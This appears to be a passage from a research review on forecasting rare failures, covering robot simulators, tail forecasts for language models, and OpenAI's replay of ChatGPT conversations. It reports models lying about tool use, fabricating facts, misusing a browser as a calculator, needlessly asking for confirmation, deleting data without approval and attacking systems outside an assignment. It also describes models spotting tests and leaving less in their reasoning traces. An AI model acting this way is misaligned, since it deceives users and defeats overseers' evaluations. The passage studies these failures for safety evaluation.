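The AI judge also scored runs too high. In about 100 runs scored by both people and the judge, the judge's average was about one point higher, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. If the judge overrates every policy equally, the ranking stays the same, but the estimated success rate is too high.

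### Small samples

Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) tested *DREAM*, another system that scans the workspace, with three policies on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and putting two pieces of fruit on a plate. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success, but these high correlations rest on few real trials. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, except for one weak policy whose two rates were equal.

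With 15 real trials per policy and task, each trial accounts for 6.7 points, so these gaps amount to one or two trials each. All five gaps are in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each were equally likely to go up or down. The simulator was probably too pessimistic, but the size of its error is very uncertain.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they compare only three policies. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be correct one time in six. If the simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation across three policies would still exceed 0.98 about 6% of the time.

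In the comparison of three simulators, each real success rate under one kind of change came from 45 runs. If two policies each had a 50% chance of success in every run, their measured rates would differ by 10 points or more about a third of the time. The ranking based on real runs could therefore easily be wrong for policies of similar quality. With five policies, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the improvement from 0.70 to 0.875 equals a handful of swaps across four rankings.

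The correlation also depends on which policies are tested, because a simulator can get a high correlation just by separating very good policies from very bad ones. Sato and colleagues added a policy trained from scratch to widen the range of performance, and Leibovich and colleagues found that their correlations rose when they removed policies similar to others in the set. Both choices are reasonable when testing a simulator, but a developer close to release usually has to choose between several good policies, and the simulator may be much worse at telling those apart.

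### A good ranking with the wrong failure rate

A simulator that ranks policies well may still give the wrong probability of failure. In one experiment with REALM, researchers replaced the banana in a pick-up task with corn, a carrot and three other objects, and briefly fine-tuned the policies for each. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies stayed the same every time. The researchers therefore could not have inferred the success rate from the ranking, even for a similar object in the same simulator.

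The score can also hide failures, because PolaRiS gives partial credit for progress. Its task of putting two foods into a bowl has four steps: reaching for a food, lifting it, placing it and placing the second one. If the steps count equally, a policy that always stops after the third scores 75% without ever completing the task.

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) give one of the clearest direct comparisons of failure rates in simulation and reality. They trained a two-wheeled robot on a digital copy of an indoor course. The robot had to weave between poles, ride up a ramp, jump a 1.2-metre gap, land on a staircase and stop upright. It succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones. Both real falls came just after the landing.

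Ten runs give only a rough failure rate, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 56%. But if the true rate were 1%, two or more falls in ten runs would happen only about 0.4% of the time, so the simulated failure rate of 1% was almost certainly too low for the real robot. Jenelten and colleagues explain that the simulated robot usually left the ramp in nearly ideal conditions, and that the real one cannot correct a large sideways tilt after landing. They varied the starting conditions when measuring success in simulation, but switched off the randomisation used in training. The 99% success rate therefore applies only to nominal physics, and a test over the whole training range might have given a lower figure.

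During development, the real robot also failed in three ways that never occurred in the simulator. It slipped off the ramp if it accelerated too hard in the turn before the ramp. If it went too fast, it flew over the staircase and hit the floor too hard. If it went too slowly, its rear wheel struck the edge of the stairs. This worked in simulation, but on the real machine it burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames.

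Over several months, Jenelten and colleagues reduced these failures by adjusting the randomisation and the course. This made the policy cautious enough to avoid the dangerous speeds while still completing the jump. However, a more cautious policy does not make the simulator more accurate. If a wheel strike has no consequences in simulation, it will not be included in the simulated failure rate, however many conditions the tester samples.

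The gap was smaller on an easier course. The robot completed 130 laps in a row on a mostly flat indoor track, using a different policy that relied on onboard cameras and laser scanners. It took 6.85 seconds per lap, compared with 6.1 in simulation. A developer who had measured the gap only on that track would have had little reason to expect a 20% failure rate on the jump.

Ranking can still save a lot of robot time. Leibovich and colleagues needed 60 to 75 minutes to test one policy, so testing only the five top-ranked policies out of 60 takes about six hours instead of 65. The developer then needs new real runs to estimate the failure rate of the final choice. After 20 runs without a failure, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the policy fails less than 14% of the time. Getting that limit below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

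### Which scenes get a real trial

Researchers also choose scenes that their simulators can represent. PolaRiS tests rigid objects, and Jain and colleagues warn that soft objects and complicated contacts are still hard to simulate. DREAM assumes rigid objects in a workspace where nothing else moves. In the comparison of three simulators, the researchers matched the simulated tasks to the real ones, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out tasks that no simulator can reproduce. For example, they would have left out the drawer with the soft-close damper unless the simulator already had a damper.

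Simulators learned from video can include more kinds of objects. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained theirs on recordings of tasks that include routing a rope and sweeping a pile of objects, and report a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. But the simulator was trained on these same tasks, so the result provides little evidence about a task that nobody has recorded.

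Jeon and colleagues tested the scenes furthest from training. They edited real starting images to look like eight unusual places, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room, and ran the same eight policies there in generated video. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena results, and they suggest using the method before sending robots to such places. But the real robots in RoboArena ran only in ordinary surroundings. The correlation therefore shows that changing the pictures barely changed the video model's ranking of the policies, but it doesn't show whether that ranking would hold in a real mine.

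## Held-out tests of forecasts for rare language model failures

Testers can run a language model without a simulator, so they avoid the sim-to-real gap. But a deployed model receives far more prompts than any test can include. If a model has no failures on 1,000 test prompts, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which would still allow up to three million failures in a billion prompts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at this scale.

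### Extending the tail

A prompt that produced a harmless answer may still have had a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance for every test prompt and extrapolate from the highest values:

1. For each prompt, find the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact piece of text, the model's own token probabilities give $p$ directly. Otherwise, sample many answers and count.
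2. Convert $p$ to a score $s=-\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. The score rises with $p$ but has no upper limit, so extrapolating it can't produce a probability above 1.
3. Let $S(s)$ be the survival function, the share of prompts that score above $s$. The highest of 1,000 scores has a survival of about 1/1,000, the second highest 2/1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to $\log S$ at the ten highest scores.
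5. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, extend the line to $\log S=-\log n$, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose the fitted line is $\log S=-2s-10$. For 1,000 prompts, $\log S$ is −6.91, so $s$ is −1.55 and $p$ is about 0.9%. For a million prompts, $\log S$ is −13.82, so $s$ is 1.91 and $p$ is about 86%. The forecast is 23% for 10,000 prompts and 63% for 100,000. A developer whose 1,000 test prompts each had at most a 0.9% chance of producing the behaviour would therefore expect at least one of a million prompts to produce it most of the time.

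The same line gives other measures of risk. In this example, about one prompt in 46,000 has more than a 50% chance of producing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every prompt once. That chance can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce a bad answer. With a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance, at least one bad answer occurs 63% of the time.

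The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families. In one of these, the Gumbel family, $\log S$ becomes nearly straight at high scores. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument that language models should belong to this family, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

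### Accuracy on held-out prompts

Jones and colleagues ran their main tests on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 others, using two Claude models and their base versions. For comparison, they also tried the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores, whereas their own method fits a line to the highest ten.

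For the worst prompt, the tail method was wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average and the log-normal method by 2.4. The tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so the average error was still below 2 percentage points.

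The tail method was more accurate with more test prompts. In forecasts for 10,000 prompts, its average error was 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts, slightly worse than the log-normal method's 2.10. With 1,000 test prompts, its error fell to 1.29, while the log-normal method's was 2.03. The improvement makes sense because the ten highest of 100 scores are the top tenth of the distribution, which may not be far enough into the tail for the line to be straight.

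An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it makes the model look safer than it is. The tail method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. The average error above counts underestimates and overestimates equally. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily while still giving the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability.

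Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other sentences with the same content. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a key piece of information. Forecasts of the worst prompt's probability of producing that information were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and 75% of them were right about whether it would exceed 50%.

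Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts (developers' standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as one that increased the model's own power. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the misaligned option more likely than not. The researchers caution that a model may act differently outside multiple-choice questions.

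A forecast also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave two models the same 90 prompts 100 times each. Gemma 3N produced harmful text about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio rose to 11 when Broadwater also counted failures to refuse, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish was counted too.

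In all of Jones and colleagues' tests, the held-out prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. The results therefore support extrapolating to more prompts of the same kind, over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six. They did not study what happens when users start sending different prompts, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

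### Two assumptions and the parts of the error

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The tail must stay straight as far as the deployment size, and the test set must contain the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. The second assumption can fail even if the test prompts are a random sample of deployment prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts.

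They split the forecast error, meaning the forecast score minus the actual highest score in deployment, into three main terms and a remainder:

$$\text{error}=T+C-G+\text{remainder}.$$

$T$, the rank term, reflects chance variation in which prompts end up in the test and deployment sets. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor. When the line is fitted to ten points, $T$ makes forecasts too high on average. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that a prompt in 1,001 exceeds, but on a logarithmic average the true figure is about one in 1,780. For the tenth highest score, the figures are close, at one in 100 and one in 105. Scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, which makes the line too steep. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high about two-thirds of the time.

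The curvature term, $C$, depends on the model. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. The occupancy term, $G$, is the shortfall from a test set that happens to lack a dangerous kind of prompt found in deployment, so it can only make the forecast too low.

A further term appears if the test and deployment prompts come from different distributions. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this term can be large even when the two distributions are almost identical by standard measures. In their construction for a deployment of $n$ prompts, about two in every $n$ prompts come from a much more dangerous group. When $n$ is a million, that group is too small to affect an overall comparison of the distributions, but it determines the worst case.

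If a developer can show that high scores are, for example, at most five times as common in deployment as in the tests, they can allow for the difference by forecasting for five times as many prompts. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for a million prompts from 86% to 94%. Like $k$ in the bound for sampled tests, the factor of five has to come from some knowledge of deployment.

### Toxic prompts from real users

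Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They based the risk score on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, drawing 44 prompts at random for each forecast and repeating this 200 times.

For each of the eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Among the Gemma 3 models, this ratio was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

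These factors probably overstate the problem for a careful developer. Schwarzer and Niekum picked the worst deployment size for each model, and the ten highest scores are almost a quarter of the 44 in the test set, so the line describes much more than the tail. A related test on one of the models used ten times as many deployment prompts as test prompts. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000, so a developer can't correct the forecast by always adding the same margin.

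### Training a model to be forecastable

If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method of extrapolation will help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model itself, with what they call forecastability training:

1. Collect many large sets of prompts and score them all.
2. Split each set at random into a small test set and a large deployment set.
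3. Forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and measure the squared error.
4. Adjust the model to reduce this error, but block the part of each adjustment that would work by raising a prompt's risk score. A separate penalty discourages other changes in the model's behaviour.
5. Repeat with new splits, then check the forecast on sets that the training never used.

The method was tested in a password game, where a small language model is instructed never to reveal a secret word. In this game, 0.32% of prompts were much better at extracting the word than the rest. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, but a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecasts for new passwords by a factor of about 60. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 57 before training and 1.8 after. Correcting the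 forecasts afterwards, or training the model only to leak less, reduced the squared error by less than a factor of 6.

The second setting was a grid on which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, which appeared in 0.15% of layouts. Forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward (15). With a correction fitted to the forecasts afterwards, the factors were 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary training.

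### Whether a predictable model is safer

The models also became safer in these two experiments. The highest probability of leaking a password fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with training aimed directly at leaks. On the grid, the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible reward fell by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary reward training.

But the safety gain depended on blocking adjustments that raise risk. Without this block, an earlier version of the training reduced the squared error in the password game from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest leak probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the block, the same version made the leak probability tiny but raised the squared error to 6.36. Predictability and safety can therefore move in opposite directions. In the extreme, a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. One larger model gave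 the password away almost every time on many prompts, and its forecast error was smaller than the small model's even before training.

A damaged model can also get a low risk score. In their first training runs on the toxic prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum measured large improvements in both forecast and risk, but then found that the three trained models they checked gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts. Most replies consisted of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had applied to the wrong token. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

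A later, gentler version is meant for developers who want to change the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, and nearly all replies to ordinary prompts stayed normal. The worst risks also fell, but in every held-out set of toxic prompts, some prompts became riskier, by up to a factor of ten.

The leak probability covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could lower it by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a larger model. The untrained version revealed the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. The other two versions, one trained for forecastability and one trained directly against leaks, never revealed it. Even if all these replies were independent, zero leaks would show only that the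 rate for such prompts is below about 1 in 2,700, so the check cannot confirm a reduction of 40 orders of magnitude.

### Small changes in wording

Testers usually try a harmful request in one wording, but users ask for the same thing in many ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much the wording matters. They began with 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get around refusals. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once with its most likely reply. When it answered each 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

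Another language model then wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 of these requests. The rewordings generally kept the original meaning and were not designed to be more effective at drawing out harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each wording, and the estimates for the same request often differed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording. For another, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%.

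These examples compare the original with the worst of 25 rewordings, so they show how far the probability can move rather than how far it usually does. The low estimates are less reliable than the high ones because importance sampling can miss a way of failing, as it missed the cables in the delivery robot example. Angell and colleagues checked the high estimates by ordinary sampling, and those rewordings soon produced harmful answers.

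If small rewordings matter this much, a test of one wording says little about the request, but a test of many wordings may still describe the whole collection. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most $\tau$. If deployment prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of $n$ exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n .$$

For example, if 1% of prompts have more than a 10% chance of causing harm, a deployment of 100 prompts will include at least one such prompt 63% of the time.

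Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and used it to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were close to the actual results at different thresholds. But because they split the rewordings at random, almost certainly every request in the 70% also appeared in the 30%. With 25 rewordings per request, the chance that a given request had none in the 30% is about 1 in 7,500. The result is good evidence that the estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests. Testing them on unfamiliar requests would require holding out whole requests, with all their rewordings.

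## Forecasts of chatbot misbehaviour checked after release

A forecast that holds for held-out prompts can still fail after release, because users may send different prompts from those in the test. A developer can check this by recording a forecast before the release and measuring the actual rate afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did so for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations with a new model:

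1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Write grading instructions for each kind and freeze them. Another model applies them to every new reply, and the share it flags is the forecast.
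5. After the release, apply the same instructions to the new model's replies to real users, and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before replying. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's use in March 2026. The researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

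The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, OpenAI's own staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. The measurement after release left out the same kinds of conversation, so the comparison gives no evidence about them. The same grader was used for both the forecast rate and the rate measured after release. If it misses half of all harassment both times, the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are half what they should be.

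### What the researchers fixed in advance

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with those of two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The other uses hard prompts, a set of real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used this set in its safety reports.

The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They kept the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses, scoring rule and statistical tests, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The main results therefore use forecasts made after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

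After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes that both favoured the simulation. One made the hard prompts look less accurate than they were. The other put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. For each stage, the table gives the p-value, which is the probability of an advantage at least this large if chance alone decided which method did better in each category.

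| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not convincingly beat either method. The final p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

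### Directions and rates

Hard prompts exist for nine of the categories, which gives 27 changes in rate over three successive releases. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts 7 (54%). For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right about 8 and the hard prompts about 9, which is close to chance.

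Extremist content accounts for much of the gap between 92% and 54%. None of the models produced it on the hard prompts, so forecasts based on those prompts showed no change three times, and each counted as a miss. Without this category, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times. Only four of the 13 large changes concern GPT-5.4, and the researchers forecast the other nine retrospectively.

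Forecasting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

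In calculator hacking, a chatbot uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But the observed rates range from below 1 to over 300 per 100,000, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easy to get, as with the robot policies. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

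The registered test also found no overall advantage for the simulation over assuming that nothing changes (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but the scoring rule gives common misbehaviours more weight. It lost about 1.6 times as much on fabricated facts and calculator hacking together as it gained on lying about tools, its best category. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% figure but not this comparison.

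Williams and colleagues report that the simulation did better than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is wrong by at least that factor in all 11, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be. A developer can, however, see beforehand where the forecast differs from the old model's rate. For GPT-5.4 it differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the rate then moved in the forecast direction in five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation forecast a fall and the rate rose. All five forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low. The researchers' own figures for direction avoid part of this problem by comparing two simulations, one for each model,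 so that errors common to both cancel out.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automatic search of that model's simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour would have revealed it before release. A search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. This rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind more common than about one reply in 35,000, but only if there are at most ten new kinds and the search notices every kind that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for the second assumption is weak, because calculator hacking is the search's only success and was fairly common.

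### Where the errors came from

Once GPT-5.4 had been in use for a while, the researchers could also replay its own conversations with the same model. This separates two sources of error. Let $f$ be the forecast, $s$ the rate when the model replays its own conversations, and $r$ the rate observed in use. Then

$$\log\frac{f}{r}=\log\frac{f}{s}+\log\frac{s}{r}.$$

The first term on the right is the input error, which arises because users' conversations changed between the two releases. The second is the environment error. For this term, the conversations and the model are the same as in real use, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the simulation. The two errors can cancel. If changed conversations double the forecast and a poor simulation halves it, the forecast is correct by chance.

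The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since corrected. Calculator hacking also requires a working browser tool, so it is probably more sensitive than harassment to how the simulation handles tools.

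The previous section's claim that testers can run a language model without a simulator holds for a model that only reads and writes text. A chatbot with tools has a sim-to-real gap, because its conditions include the tools, their responses and the developer's hidden instructions as well as the conversation. Here the sampled conversations satisfied the coverage assumption fairly well but the environment did not, so replaying more conversations would have made the forecast for calculator hacking more precise without making it more accurate.

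The input error was small partly because the releases studied were a few months apart and served the same product. Even so, for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between releases, although updates to the hidden instructions may explain some of this. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

### Tests that a model recognises

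If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, then tests have to match real use in how often the model classes them as tests. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 by showing a separate copy of the model complete records of its work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

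So the model classified at least 94% of real conversations as ordinary use, but at most 1.1% of the test records. Conditions that look like ordinary use are about 86 times as common in deployment as in those tests. If looking like a test were the only difference that mattered, then by the earlier bound with $k=86$, a failure rate of 0.1% in the tests would be compatible with a rate of up to 8.6% in deployment.

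A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its reply, for thoughts about being graded or monitored. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the records from two groups of alignment tests. For replayed conversations, every measure was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

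The remaining suspicion of a test often has an ordinary cause, such as a tool error or an unexpected change to a file. According to a reply in the comments on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, such events prompt this suspicion in real use as well.

### Later releases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, contains forecasts for the next model and describes the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. Nobody could check those forecasts fairly afterwards because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation had changed so much by July that the rates were no longer comparable. For harassment, the April forecast for GPT-5.5 was 56 violations per 100,000 replies and the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. The July simulations found no significant difference between the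 two models, so most of the drop probably comes from changes in the measurement.

The simulation itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The errors for harmful content were mostly consistent with chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance. These figures measure only the environment error, because the conversations were already known.

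OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. It tested each category at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so testing ten categories with no real change would give one false positive on average.

### Coding agents

An agent that edits files and runs commands is much harder to replay. Its next step depends on the state of other systems, and giving an unreleased model access to those systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The second model could look up the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

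To test realism, researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending for the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This was after eight rounds of tuning against that judge. In later releases the figure was about 42%.

These forecasts have had one rough check. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use.

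The simulation predicted an improvement for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal tasks in which a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra may be more suspicious in general, or it may notice flaws in the simulation. The original traffic came from a mix of other models, so comparing Astra's rate with it cannot show which explanation is correct.

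After OpenAI removed every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This does not rule out suspicion that a model left out of its reasoning trace, and Astra's traces contain less incriminating information than those of earlier models, according to the same document. Because the monitor relies on the traces, some of the fall in flags could be due to misbehaviour it missed.

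The same card summarises tests of Astra by two outside groups, which had similar doubts about their own results. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack systems outside its assignment in simulated security exercises, but could not tell how much of this happened because the model had realised the systems were fake. A model that recognises a test can therefore look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

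### Public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the main study. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that supplied the toxic prompts in the previous section. These conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The method's forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, its forecasts were correct 64% of the time.

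In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with tools and long tasks, where WildChat differs most from current use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

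Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning trace. Hiding the trace from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two rankings of these models had a correlation of 0.97. Neither method's scores have been compared with real failure rates at the other companies, and the rankings may agree because both methods mostly measure ordinary quality. The judge may also favour OpenAI's models.

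### New uses, long conversations and rare failures

Replay estimates how a new model would respond to requests people made to an old one. If the new model can do more, people will ask it for different things, and a new tool leads to requests that no old conversation contains. The GPT-5 releases provide no test of replay after such a jump in capability.

The method also replaces only one reply. In a real conversation the user reacts to that reply, and a small mistake can lead to a larger one later. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments used chat conversations, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps after the replay stops.

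Measuring rare failures requires larger samples than anyone has replayed. OpenAI does not expect replaying conversations to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues propose importance sampling, with extra replays of the conversations likely to cause failures. Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts is another option, but neither approach can find a failure that depends on a tool the old conversations did not include.

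## Observations of weather models in record-breaking events

Meteorologists can check a weather forecast every day, while OpenAI can check its chatbot forecasts only after a release. Some days bring heat, wind or rain beyond anything in a model's training data, and the errors on those days come from shifts that occurred naturally.

A physics-based weather model solves equations for the motion of the air. A learned model replaces these equations with a neural network (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026). The network takes in the state of the global atmosphere on a grid and outputs the state 6 to 24 hours later. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast to ten days or more. Developers train the network on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.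 Most use a reanalysis called ERA5.

### Forecast spread and disagreement between models

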